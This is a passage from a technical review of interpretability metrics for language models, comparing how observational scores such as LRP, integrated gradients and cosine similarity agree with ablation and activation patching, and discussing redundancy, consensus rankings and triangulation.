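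Eswar and colleagues also removed the rows that each metric ranked most important, a test in which more damage indicates a better ranking. With 30% of rows removed, the consensus did not do the most damage in any of the five models. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity reached 8.3 million for LRP, 1.5 million for the consensus and 1.4 million for IG. These differences mean little, because a model that guessed evenly among its roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The consensus therefore helped to find unimportant rows that could be left out, but a researcher studying a mechanism needs to find the most important ones.

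### Layer-matched and shuffled-rank controls

A consensus might do well for a trivial reason, such as taking its rows from layers where removal does little harm. Eswar and colleagues ran several controls on two models, again with 30% as the cut-off:

| Rows removed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| Lowest by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Lowest by IG | 98 | 229 |
| Lowest by consensus | 66 | 187 |
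| Random, layer-matched to LRP | 459 | 649 |
| Random, layer-matched to IG | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Lowest by LRP averaged with shuffled IG | 119 | 276 |
| Lowest by both LRP and IG | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Lowest by LRP only | 28.0 | 63.1 |
| Lowest by IG only | 28.3 | 41.7 |

A layer-matched control removes the same number of rows from each layer as the selection under test, but picks the rows at random within each layer. This separates the effect of choosing the right layers from the effect of choosing the right rows. Both controls did much more damage than the consensus, and Eswar and colleagues conclude that depth alone doesn't explain the consensus's success. They did not report a control matched to the consensus's own distribution over layers, which would have been the most direct test.

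As a control, removing random rows in LRP's layer proportions did less damage (459) than removing the rows LRP chose (830), and the same happened on Qwen3-8B. LRP's large advantage over fully random removal at this cut-off therefore came from how it spread its selection over the layers, while its choice of rows within them increased the damage. IG's choice of rows did help, giving 98 against 1,301 for its control.

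A layer-matched control works for neurons and attention heads but not for whole layers. If each component is a layer, taking the same number of components from each layer as the original selection did reproduces that selection. A researcher who ranks whole layers has to rely on other comparisons, such as applying the same metrics to another task.

The shuffled-rank control tests whether averaging helps regardless of what the second ranking contains. Eswar and colleagues kept LRP's ranks, shuffled IG's ranks among the rows, and averaged the two. Perplexity was 119, worse than the real consensus's 66. They take this as evidence that averaging alone did not produce the benefit.

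Most of the consensus's improvement over LRP alone did not require IG's ranks. Averaging LRP with pure noise lowered the perplexity from 830 to 119, while averaging it with IG lowered it to 66. One possible explanation is that LRP's lowest ranks include some rows that the model depends on heavily, and the noise moved some of them out of the selection. A fairer baseline for the consensus is IG alone, which had a perplexity of 98.

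### How many rows the selections removed

Removing the intersection, the rows that both metrics placed in their lowest 30%, seems to give the best result. It left LLaMA-3.1-8B almost unharmed, at 10.7 against 10.6. Removing the rows that only LRP placed there gave 28.0, also well below the consensus. Eswar and colleagues conclude that rows on which the metrics disagree carry a stronger signal than the agreed set, but both selections must contain fewer rows than the consensus, and removing fewer rows does less damage anyway.

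The appendix on these controls doesn't give the number of rows, but it can be estimated from the other figures there. Of the rows that the consensus removed, 65.9% were in the lowest 30% of both metrics. Any row in the intersection is also in the consensus selection, so the intersection contains about 0.659 × 30% ≈ 20% of all rows. That leaves about 10% for LRP only and 10% for IG only. Two selections of 30% that share 20% have a Jaccard index of 20/40 = 0.50, which is close to the reported values of 0.50 for attention rows and 0.49 for MLP rows.

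The fair comparison is with a consensus selection of the same size:

| Share of rows removed (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | Consensus | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 16.2 | 28.0 (LRP only) |
| About 20% | 30.0 | 10.7 (intersection) |

When the same number of rows was removed, removing those that only LRP ranked low did more damage than removing the consensus selection. The same is true on Qwen3-8B, where the figures are 63.1 and 28.8. On this test, the disputed rows' apparent advantage came from removing only a third as many of them.

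The intersection still looks better than the consensus at equal size, but its reported perplexity is hard to accept. The consensus's lowest 5% of rows should almost all lie inside the intersection, and removing only those rows gave a perplexity of 12.6. Removing the intersection should remove nearly all of the same rows and four times as many in total, so it would be surprising if it did less damage. The intersection may have contained far fewer rows than the published overlap implies. The result is weak evidence that intersection beats averaging until someone repeats the test and reports the row counts.

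### Stability and agreement without validity

A metric that gives the same ranking on different samples of text can still measure the wrong thing, though researchers sometimes trust a metric for that stability. Eswar and colleagues compared each metric's ranking from 8 passages with its ranking from 128. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.994 for mean activation and 0.9998 for Wanda, yet both metrics failed the removal test. IG (0.965), the consensus (0.945) and LRP (0.913) were less stable but did far less damage.

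Agreement between metrics was no better a guide. Wanda and mean activation, the pair that failed, had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, while LRP and IG had a correlation of only 0.65.

Low agreement didn't show that either metric had failed. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows for their role in refusing harmful requests, using LRP and IG. Of all the rows in either metric's top 1%, only 3–6% were in both, about ten times the chance level. Intervening on either set changed the behaviour. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, layer-matched random rows had a much weaker effect than LRP's set, so the choice of rows mattered. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can produce it. Taking the intersection would have discarded about nine-tenths of each effective set.

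### Consensus as the yardstick

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) uses consensus to judge the metrics themselves. It compares six ways of finding neurons that represent a linguistic concept, such as a part of speech, in three language models. Nobody knows which neurons are the right ones. The usual test is to train a classifier on the selected neurons, but in BERT, 100 randomly chosen neurons gave 92% accuracy, against 95–98% for four of the methods. The test also tends to favour methods that are themselves based on classifiers.

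They therefore assumed that neurons found by several methods are more informative, and scored each method in two ways. The first score is the method's average Jaccard index with the other methods. The second, called NeuronVote, merges the other methods' rankings with a Borda-style count and measures the method's overlap with the merged ranking. They averaged both scores over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

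| Method, on BERT | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless (difference in mean activation) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Elastic net classifier | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Lasso classifier | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| IoU (co-occurrence of activation and concept) | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian classifier | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Fan and colleagues describe Probeless as the most reliable method, but the scores show only that it is the most typical. Treating that as reliability is circular, because the procedure scores each method against the others' selections and never checks any selection against the model's behaviour. A method that found the right neurons when the other five missed them would score lowest.

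The consensus also depends on which methods are included. Lasso, ridge and elastic net are the same linear classifier with different penalties, and elastic net combines the penalties of the other two. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the result, and recommend including diverse methods and inspecting each pair. Their results offer some evidence against such a skew, since Probeless came first although it trains no classifier, and ridge scored poorly despite its similarity to lasso and elastic net.

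A vote among metrics can go badly wrong, as the removal test on LLaMA-3.1-8B shows. When the five metrics other than the consensus and random scores are ranked by their average Spearman correlation with the other four, mean activation comes first with 0.20 and IG comes last with −0.18. This is because weight size, Wanda and mean activation agree with one another and outnumber LRP and IG. Yet removing 30% of rows gave a perplexity of about 140,000 with mean activation and 98 with IG.

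## How far observational and interventional metrics have agreed

The vote among metrics on LLaMA-3.1-8B went wrong because it compared observational metrics only with one another. A more direct check is to rank the same components by an observational metric and an interventional one, then correlate the two rankings. Published correlations vary from −0.45 to 0.97. Some of this variation reflects real differences between metrics and between networks, and some comes from how researchers set up the tests.

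### Metrics that measure different quantities

A reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs one number rating the answer. Because the model has only one output, a component's direct contribution is the dot product of the component's output with a single fixed vector. For the observational ranking, Nadaf calculated this contribution for the 32 attention blocks and 32 MLP blocks of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. For the interventional ranking, Nadaf ran each model on the better of two answers and replaced one block's output, at every token, with its output on the worse answer. Both rankings used absolute scores.

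| What the pair of answers tested | ρ in Skywork | ρ in ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the MLP blocks of the last three layers had the largest direct contributions, while patching had the largest effects in the first two MLP blocks and the first attention block. The two top-three lists don't overlap, but the same would be true of 86% of random orderings of 64 components. For correctness, patching had the largest effects in the attention blocks of the 10th, 12th and 15th layers.

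Nadaf attributes the pattern to redundancy. Parallel paths can make up for a missing late block, but nothing downstream can repair the damage from a missing early one.

Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, as Nadaf acknowledges. The direct contributions were consistent across pairs, and in every test the last MLP block was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs. Nadaf did not check whether the patching results were also consistent across pairs, because patching all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair.

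The patching scores also look doubtful. Patching Skywork's first MLP block changed the reward by 30.3, but the rewards for better and worse answers on helpfulness differed by only 6.4 on average. A patch that transferred only what distinguishes the two answers should change the reward by roughly that difference. Because the answers are different texts, patching every token usually replaces the activation for one word with the activation for an unrelated word. When this happens in the first layer, the disruption carries through all the later ones. The early blocks may therefore rank highly because patching them disrupts the model in general. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, by Zhang and Nanda, sets aside the first three layers of GPT-2 XL for a similar reason, as the first MLP block strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task.

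Depth alone would also make the correlation negative if direct contributions tended to grow towards the output while patching effects tended to shrink. The published p-value of 0.0002 for the correlation of −0.445 doesn't adjust for this. The six correlations are reasonable evidence that direct contribution didn't predict patching effects on these examples, but weak evidence that the two are inversely related.

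Cosine similarity is even less like an intervention. Hinostroza and colleagues proved that a layer with a tiny cosine score may be essential, and a small example shows how. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers per token. The model chooses the first answer if the first number is larger than the second, and otherwise chooses the second answer. It ignores the third number. The first answer is always right.

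| Layer | Stream after the layer | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | (0, 1, 0) | |
| 1 | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| 3 | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number, which doesn't affect the model's answer. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number, which barely changes the vector's direction because the vector is already so long. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to the first number and subtracts 100 from the third. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, so the stream ends at (0, 1, 0) and the model always gives the wrong answer. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes layer 2's score as small as desired. The example needs a later layer that amplifies a small change and other layers that make large changes with no effect on the answer.

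Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from three language models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation indicates agreement, because removing an important layer lowers accuracy. The metrics therefore agreed moderately at best. In OLMo, layer 16 had a low cosine score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%.

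They also report that the cosine score gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This sounds worse than it is, because they ranked 28 layers and a random ordering would be wrong 96.4% of the time. More informatively, they classify 53.6% of the rankings as substantially wrong.

The test's design probably lowered the correlations. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers because these were obviously important outliers, which narrowed the range of scores. The two metrics also used different inputs. On four of the datasets, for example, the cosine score averaged over every token in long sequences of joined examples, while accuracy depended on the last token of each separate example.

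Pooling ten tasks has a similar effect. Cosine scores were nearly the same on every dataset, but the accuracy lost by removing a layer varied. Removing layer 14 from OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions and about 1% on programming instructions, so the cosine scores can't match both results.

In one pruning test, the interventional metric (accuracy) did better than the observational one (cosine score) only when it used suitable data. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B and measured average accuracy on eight tasks. The full model scored 70.0%. The pruned model scored 67.5% when they chose which layers to remove by accuracy on each task's own training data, and 59.5% when they chose by cosine score. When they chose by accuracy on general web text, it scored only 50.2%, compared with about 60% for the cosine score.

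How much fine-tuning changes a component's weights is another observational score. In an exploratory 2026 experiment on a language model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, this score had a correlation of ρ = −0.167 with the effect of restoring a component's activations from the original model. The experiment covered 1,008 attention heads and slices of MLP blocks, but only the 200 with the largest weight changes were patched individually. The correlation therefore seems to cover only those 200, which could hide a positive relation across the full set. It also comes from a single training run.

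### Redundancy

Redundancy is the most common explanation for low agreement. Suppose that one attention head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and another adds 0.5. The first has a backup, a third head that adds nothing but would add 2.0 if the first were missing. Ablating the first head leaves the logit difference unchanged, while ablating the second lowers it by 0.5. Direct contribution ranks the first head above the second, and ablation ranks them the other way round. Both measurements are correct. A researcher has to ablate the first head and its backup together to discover that the model depends on them.

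*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* offers the most detailed evidence for this account. It used small transformers, with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven numbers and tested on sequences of eight to eleven. Each of the 20 components (16 heads and four MLP blocks) had two scores. The observational score was the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's weights, and the interventional score was the accuracy lost by ablating the component.

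| Task | Trained networks | Mean ρ (ablation to the average) | Range across networks | Mean ρ (ablation to zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 9 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.64 | 0.34 |

The difference between the tasks is convincing. ρ exceeded 0.45, roughly the value needed for a p-value below 0.05 with 20 components, in all the networks that reversed sequences but in only three of the ten that sorted them. The paper interprets the lowest ρ, −0.18, as showing that the gradient is inversely predictive. That interpretation is too strong, because about 45% of random orderings of 20 components would give a ρ at least that far from zero.

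In the sorting networks, the disagreements varied by layer. The paper calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. Of the 35 Bloats among the attention heads, 21 were in the second layer and none were in the last, which contained 17 of the 31 Heroes. The paper proposes that the Bloats are redundant with one another. Ablating one Bloat lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating a network's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points, which the paper describes as a 14-fold difference.

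That ratio exaggerates the effect because it divides the joint drop by the mean of the single drops rather than by their sum. If four heads had completely independent effects of equal size, the same calculation would give a ratio of 4. With an average of 3.5 Bloats per network, the single drops add up to about 11 points, so the joint drop was about four times the sum. (If the joint test covered only two heads per network, the ratio would be about seven.)

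A ratio of four is still good evidence that the effects don't simply add up. However, the ratio varies a lot between networks. In one network, ablating a single Bloat head caused an average drop of 9 points and ablating them all together caused a drop of 14, which is less than the sum of two average single-head drops. The paper also lacks a control that ablates the same number of other heads together. A network with only 16 heads might fail after losing any three or four of them.

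Joint ablation also changes which ranking looks better. When the study ablated two components at a time, the result depended on the task:

| Components ablated together | Accuracy lost, reversing | Accuracy lost, sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top two Hidden Heroes | 36.4 points | 13.9 points |
| Top two Gradient Bloats | 10.1 points | 25.4 points |

On sorting, the components that the gradient ranked highly had a larger effect when ablated as a pair than those that single ablation ranked highly. The gradient was therefore the better guide to joint effects on sorting, the task where it agreed less with single ablation.

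Redundancy explains the Bloats' small ablation scores but not their large gradients. If the output is flat because one of two heads is enough, the gradient is near zero for both, and both metrics rate the heads as unimportant. The large gradients may have more to do with depth. In the sorting networks, the average gradient was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the last. Ranking heads within each layer would remove this trend and show how much the metrics still disagree.

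The results also have little bearing on circuit discovery, which rarely uses the size of weight gradients. Attribution patching, for example, uses the gradients of activations and gives a score of zero to any head that behaves identically on both prompts, even if the gradient of its weights is large.

### Approximations to an intervention

Agreement ought to be higher when the observational metric is an estimate of the interventional one. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by using a synonym, changing "left" to "right", naming an absent object, or deleting the text. They then measured how restoring a layer's original activation changed the error in the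 predicted movement.

| Model | Spearman ρ | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.972 | 0.946 |
| π0.5 | 0.097 | 0.089 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.251 | 0.097 |

Instructions with reversed directions caused the clearest failures in π0.5. In four layers, attribution patching estimated an effect close to zero, but activation patching found a strongly negative one. Leaving out those instructions raised ρ only to 0.25, so most of the disagreement must have another cause. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the estimate gets worse further from the output because more nonlinear steps follow. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was nearly perfect in GR00T N1.7, whose movement-generating module has 32 layers.

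The correlation of 0.972 may overstate how well the metrics agree on the order of the layers. The published p-values imply about 98 data points for GR00T N1.7 and 63 for π0.5, and each point is apparently one layer under one kind of altered instruction. If deleting the instruction has a larger effect than a synonym in every layer, both metrics will reflect that, and the pooled correlation will be high even if they order the layers differently for each kind of instruction. Separate correlations for each kind would show whether the layer orders agree. Wulff and Cangelosi also used the attribution results to choose which layers to patch, so the comparison could leave out a layer whose importance attribution patching had missed.

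Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a looser approximation. In a linear network, it gives exactly the same scores as leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and measures the change in output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this agreement holds in BERT, a transformer fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The study scored words rather than layers, but the comparison is of the same kind.

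Attention multiplies each word's vector by a weight. One version of the method, AttnLRP, divides relevance equally between the vector and the weight. Another, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the vectors. The table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with leave-one-out and its score on a removal test. The test removes words in order of relevance, once from least to most relevant and once from most to least, and compares the model's outputs. A higher score means a better ranking.

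| Metric | r, single sentences | r, full reviews | Removal test, sentences | Removal test, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On single sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP did. You et al. attribute the gap partly to softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights. When a layer spreads its attention evenly, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights, but removing a word can change them a lot. Skipping the softmax step helped most in the middle and later layers.

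On full reviews, both versions scored about twice as high as leave-one-out on the removal test, even though each correlated with leave-one-out at only about 0.25. The reason is probably redundancy again, because a long review expresses the same opinion so many times that removing one favourable word hardly matters, while removing all of them does. A low correlation with single removals is therefore not enough to reject a metric, particularly if the researcher plans to remove many components at once.

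Some of the disagreement comes from LRP itself. You et al. give the example of a network that multiplies its inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives the 4 a relevance of 12 and the other two inputs 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 instead. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. They also compared two orderings of the same multiplications in a small image classifier. The outputs were identical, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, so no external metric could agree fully with both.

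### Variants of one intervention

Interventional metrics also disagree with one another, which makes a low correlation with any one of them harder to interpret. Zhang and Nanda showed this in 2023 by changing one detail of activation patching at a time, including how to alter the prompt. Some researchers added random noise to the vectors of the important words, and others replaced those words with similar ones, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16. With replacement words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

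Zhang and Nanda also tested a "Mary and John" sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier research had identified the heads involved. With probability as the output measure, adding noise and replacing a name each detected six of 13 known heads, with at most four in common. They suspect that noise disturbs the model in ways that real text never would. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name into the answer gave that name an average attention of 0.58. When the name was replaced, these heads attended to the new right answer, but with noise they divided their attention between the two names.

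The results also depended on which words were altered. Altering the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three name-copying heads, while altering the first mention and the other name revealed all three with almost every technique. Patching traces whatever information differs between the prompts, so the two experiments in effect tested different steps of the computation.

Zhang and Nanda also patched several neighbouring MLP blocks at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects from patching each block alone. Joint patching usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum, and in one set of tests the peak was 1.40 to 1.75 times as high. Unlike the 14-fold figure for the sorting networks, these ratios are relative to the sum of the single effects, so they directly measure how much the blocks' effects depend on one another.

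*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two tests of whether two whole layers are interchangeable. Replacement copies one layer's weights into the other's position, so one layer runs twice and the other doesn't run at all. Interchange swaps the two, so both run but in the opposite order. Each test's score is the resulting change in the model's predicted probabilities, and a low score suggests one of the layers is safe to remove.

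In Qwen3-8B, the two tests selected different layers for removal, and removing those chosen by interchange did several times less damage than removing those chosen by replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the damage was about the same whichever test Garcia followed, even though in Llama interchange gave lower scores than replacement for every pair of neighbouring layers. A difference in scores therefore doesn't always change which layers a researcher should choose. The gap between the tests also grew during training in two Pythia models, so a result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished model.

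Garcia also included an observational metric, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two layers' activations are by comparing which inputs produce similar activations in each. On Qwen3-8B, removing the layer selected by CKA (layer 7) raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the one selected by Interchange (layer 17) raised it by 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% for CKA and 10.2% for Interchange. These figures all come from one collection of Wikipedia text, so the size of Interchange's advantage may differ on other text.

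A replacement score can use the worse of the two directions (copying the first layer over the second, or the second over the first) or the average of both. This choice made little difference in Qwen3-8B, where the two definitions had a ρ of 0.97 over 32 pairs of neighbouring layers and the same top five pairs. The larger disagreements came from changing what the intervention does to the network.

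### When agreement was high or low

The highest correlation was between attribution patching and activation patching, which estimate the same quantity. Estimating the same quantity doesn't guarantee agreement, however, since the two metrics barely correlated in π0.5. A researcher who wants to rely on attribution patching should check it against activation patching on the model and type of prompt they are studying.

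Agreement was also high on sequence reversal, where components mattered more individually, and lower on sorting, where some heads had large effects only in combination. Direct contribution and cosine similarity don't account for later layers, so there is less reason to expect either to match the effect of an intervention.

Some of the low agreement values were avoidable. Nadaf measured direct contributions at the last token but patched every token, and Hinostroza and colleagues gave their two metrics different inputs. Using the same prompts, token positions and output measure for both metrics removes these causes of disagreement with little extra effort.

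The importance of each condition is harder to judge. Several comparisons between observational and interventional metrics varied the task or the model while keeping the metrics fixed, but none isolates the effect of redundancy. For example, sorting differs from reversing in ways other than redundancy, and the two robot-control models have different architectures.

A researcher who finds a low correlation can test for redundancy by ablating the disputed components one at a time and then all together. If the joint drop is much larger than the sum of the single drops, the components probably back one another up. If the two are about equal, the more likely cause is a poor approximation or a mismatch in the test. The difference is better to report than the ratio, because the single drops can add up to almost zero. In one of the sorting networks, ablating a single Bloat raised accuracy by half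 a point on average, while ablating them all lowered it from 73% to zero.

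## What agreement can and cannot show about mechanism

When metrics A and B both select layers 7 to 10, their agreement is evidence that those layers matter to the behaviour. This evidence is weaker if the metrics tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement alone does not establish that the layers produce the behaviour, or how. That requires a mechanism, which is an account of which components compute the behaviour and how they do it. The account must also correctly predict what happens when a researcher changes those components.

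### How much a second metric adds

Suppose each metric flags 80% of the layers that are relevant to a behaviour and 20% of those that aren't. A relevant layer is then four times as likely to be flagged as an irrelevant one, so a flag multiplies the odds of relevance by 4. If 10% of layers are relevant, the odds start at 1 to 9. One flag raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

If a second metric with independent errors flags the same layer, the odds rise by another factor of 4 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. If it makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 31%.

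Most pairs of metrics fall somewhere in between. Let c be the correlation between the two metrics' flags among relevant layers, and assume it is the same among irrelevant ones. Both metrics flag a relevant layer with probability 0.64 + 0.16c and an irrelevant one with probability 0.04 + 0.16c. The ratio of the two is what agreement multiplies the odds by:

| c | Odds multiplied by | Probability of relevance | Share of A's flagged layers that B also flags |
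|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 16 | 64% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 49% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 40% | 69% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 4 | 31% | 100% |

A modest correlation of 0.25 removes nearly half of the multiplier. The last column is a reason not to treat high overlap as reassuring, because metrics that share more errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. At these error rates, an overlap of 80% would suggest shared errors, though it could also mean that the metrics are much more accurate than assumed here, and the overlap alone can't distinguish the two.

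The same calculation applies to layers that only one metric flags. The flag and the missing flag cancel out, so the probability that such a layer matters is still 10%, as it was before the researcher ran either metric.

*Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) traces this use of several methods, called triangulation, to the social scientist Norman Denzin in 1970. Epidemiologists later recommended it for studying the causes of disease, provided that the methods rest on different assumptions. Two metrics that share assumptions don't meet that condition, even if their formulas look different.

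### How metrics come to share errors

Some metrics agree because they are mathematically related. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied a sparse autoencoder that splits the layer 7 activations of GPT-2 small into 32,768 directions, or features. They trained a probe (a simple classifier) on these features to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then scored each feature's importance to the probe with integrated gradients, with the gradient multiplied by the activation, and with SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over every order of switching features from a baseline to their actual values.

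If the probe is linear, all three metrics give feature j the same score:

score = wⱼ × (xⱼ − bⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight in the probe, xⱼ its activation and bⱼ its baseline. The gradient is constant, so averaging it along a line doesn't change it, and the order of switching doesn't matter either. The three rankings correlate at exactly 1, which confirms only that the code works.

With a probe that had one hidden layer, the metrics could differ, and ρ between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 over 116 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised each feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful":

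| Metric | Probe | ρ with size of effect | ρ with signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three metrics | Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP | One hidden layer | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | One hidden layer | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × activation | One hidden layer | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Probe weight alone | Linear | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The three related metrics weakly predicted the size of the effect but did not predict its direction. Only the probe weight, a much cruder score, predicted the direction.

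The formula suggests that sampling noise is the reason. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's score over 2,000 test sentences and took the baseline from 100 other sentences. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the average of xⱼ − bⱼ is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly arbitrary. All the metrics used the same 100 sentences, so this shared noise could make their scores agree. Scores for single sentences, which don't have this problem, did slightly better on direction, with mean correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

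The metrics also did poorly on the same kind of edit. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, a feature whose activation had changed outscored one whose activation hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted the one opinionated word from a sentence, this happened 51–52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

They conclude that agreement between metrics is not evidence that a metric finds causally important features. But the correlations may also be low because the metrics explained the probe while the interventions tested GPT-2 itself, and a feature can matter to one and not the other. A more direct test of agreement would measure whether features that several metrics rank highly have larger effects than features that only one ranks highly.

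Metrics with unrelated formulas can still share a confound in the data. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined the common practice of looking for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary web text. They ranked features by three metrics: the standardised difference in mean activation, how well the activation separates the two kinds of text, and how much more often the feature is active on reasoning text. On one layer of Gemma-3-4B, the three metrics gave largely the same top 100 features.

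But worked solutions also differ from web text in style. They contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that merely detects "wait" scores well on all three metrics. To test for this, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Of the 100 features selected by each metric on that layer, 90, 95 and 96 became more active. Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, the share ranged from 45% to 90%.

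These totals include small effects, and Ma and colleagues counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. But the finding doesn't depend on the small effects, since 63 of the 100 features chosen by the difference in means showed a large effect.

They then asked another language model to find counterexamples for 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. The model wrote ordinary text that activated each feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not, and none of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. This result is less conclusive, because a thorough search can find exceptions to almost any description. It would help to run the same search on a feature already known to track meaning and check that the feature passes.

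New data exposed the confound because the inserted words separated style from reasoning. A fourth metric based on the same two sets of text would not have exposed it.

Two metrics run with the same settings could also agree closely even though another reasonable choice of settings would have changed both results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares the claims about a circuit that result from different defensible choices of analysis. Of these claims, 48% place the circuit in early layers, 44% in late layers and 9% in middle layers. Two claims picked at random would disagree about the part of the network 57% of the time, and about the full claim, which includes the circuit's size, 73% of the time.

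Researchers can also make two metrics agree more by changing how the model is trained, without changing the metrics. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this by rewarding a model when the gradient and integrated gradients gave similar scores. The training made the model's output closer to a linear function of its input, and a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Linearity only partly explains the increased agreement, because a standard training penalty on large weights made other models about as linear with almost no gain in agreement.

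To check that the explanations were still meaningful, the researchers added random input features with no predictive value. On an electricity-price dataset, LIME put at least one of these in its top five for 11.8% of predictions from ordinary models and 9.1% from models trained for agreement. Random scores would have done so over 98% of the time. The explanations were still informative, but the test only rules out gross failure and doesn't show that the agreed order of the useful features is right.

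### Why disagreement does not rule out a mechanism

Two metrics can disagree about a mechanism that both describe correctly, because one may test whether a component is necessary and the other whether it is sufficient. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains when the answers differ by treating a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. Suppose two components produce an output of 1 between them:

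| Gate | Output lost when one component is corrupted | Output regained when one component is restored |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both are needed | 1 | 0 |
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER: each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Corrupting components one at a time finds those in an AND gate but misses those in an OR gate, while restoring them one at a time does the opposite. A circuit can also reproduce the model's output with only one branch of each OR gate, so two metrics could both be right even if they pick different branches and have few components in common.

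In an exploratory 2026 experiment, a prompt listed a peach, an orange, a grape and a mango, counted off the first three, and left the small language model Qwen1.5-1.8B to name the mango. An altered prompt counted off the peach, mango and grape instead, so the answer was the orange. Copying the output of layer 12's attention block from the original run into the altered run moved the logit difference 80% of the way towards "Mango". Zeroing the same block in the original run left 93% of the logit difference intact. The block would therefore rank near the top by patching but near the bottom by ablation.

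The experimenter attributed this to redundancy in the original prompt, which seems right. The redundancy may come from the order of the count, which matches the list, so a model can get the answer by copying. In the altered prompt, copying gives the wrong fruit, and the model has to identify the missing one. Zeroing the block on that prompt left neither fruit clearly more likely as the model's answer. The copying explanation is a guess from one pair of prompts, but a researcher could test it by shuffling the order of the count.

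Two heads in the block also behaved much like an AND gate. Each restored 17% of the logit difference alone, and together they restored 75%. A ranking that scores each head separately would understate the importance of both.

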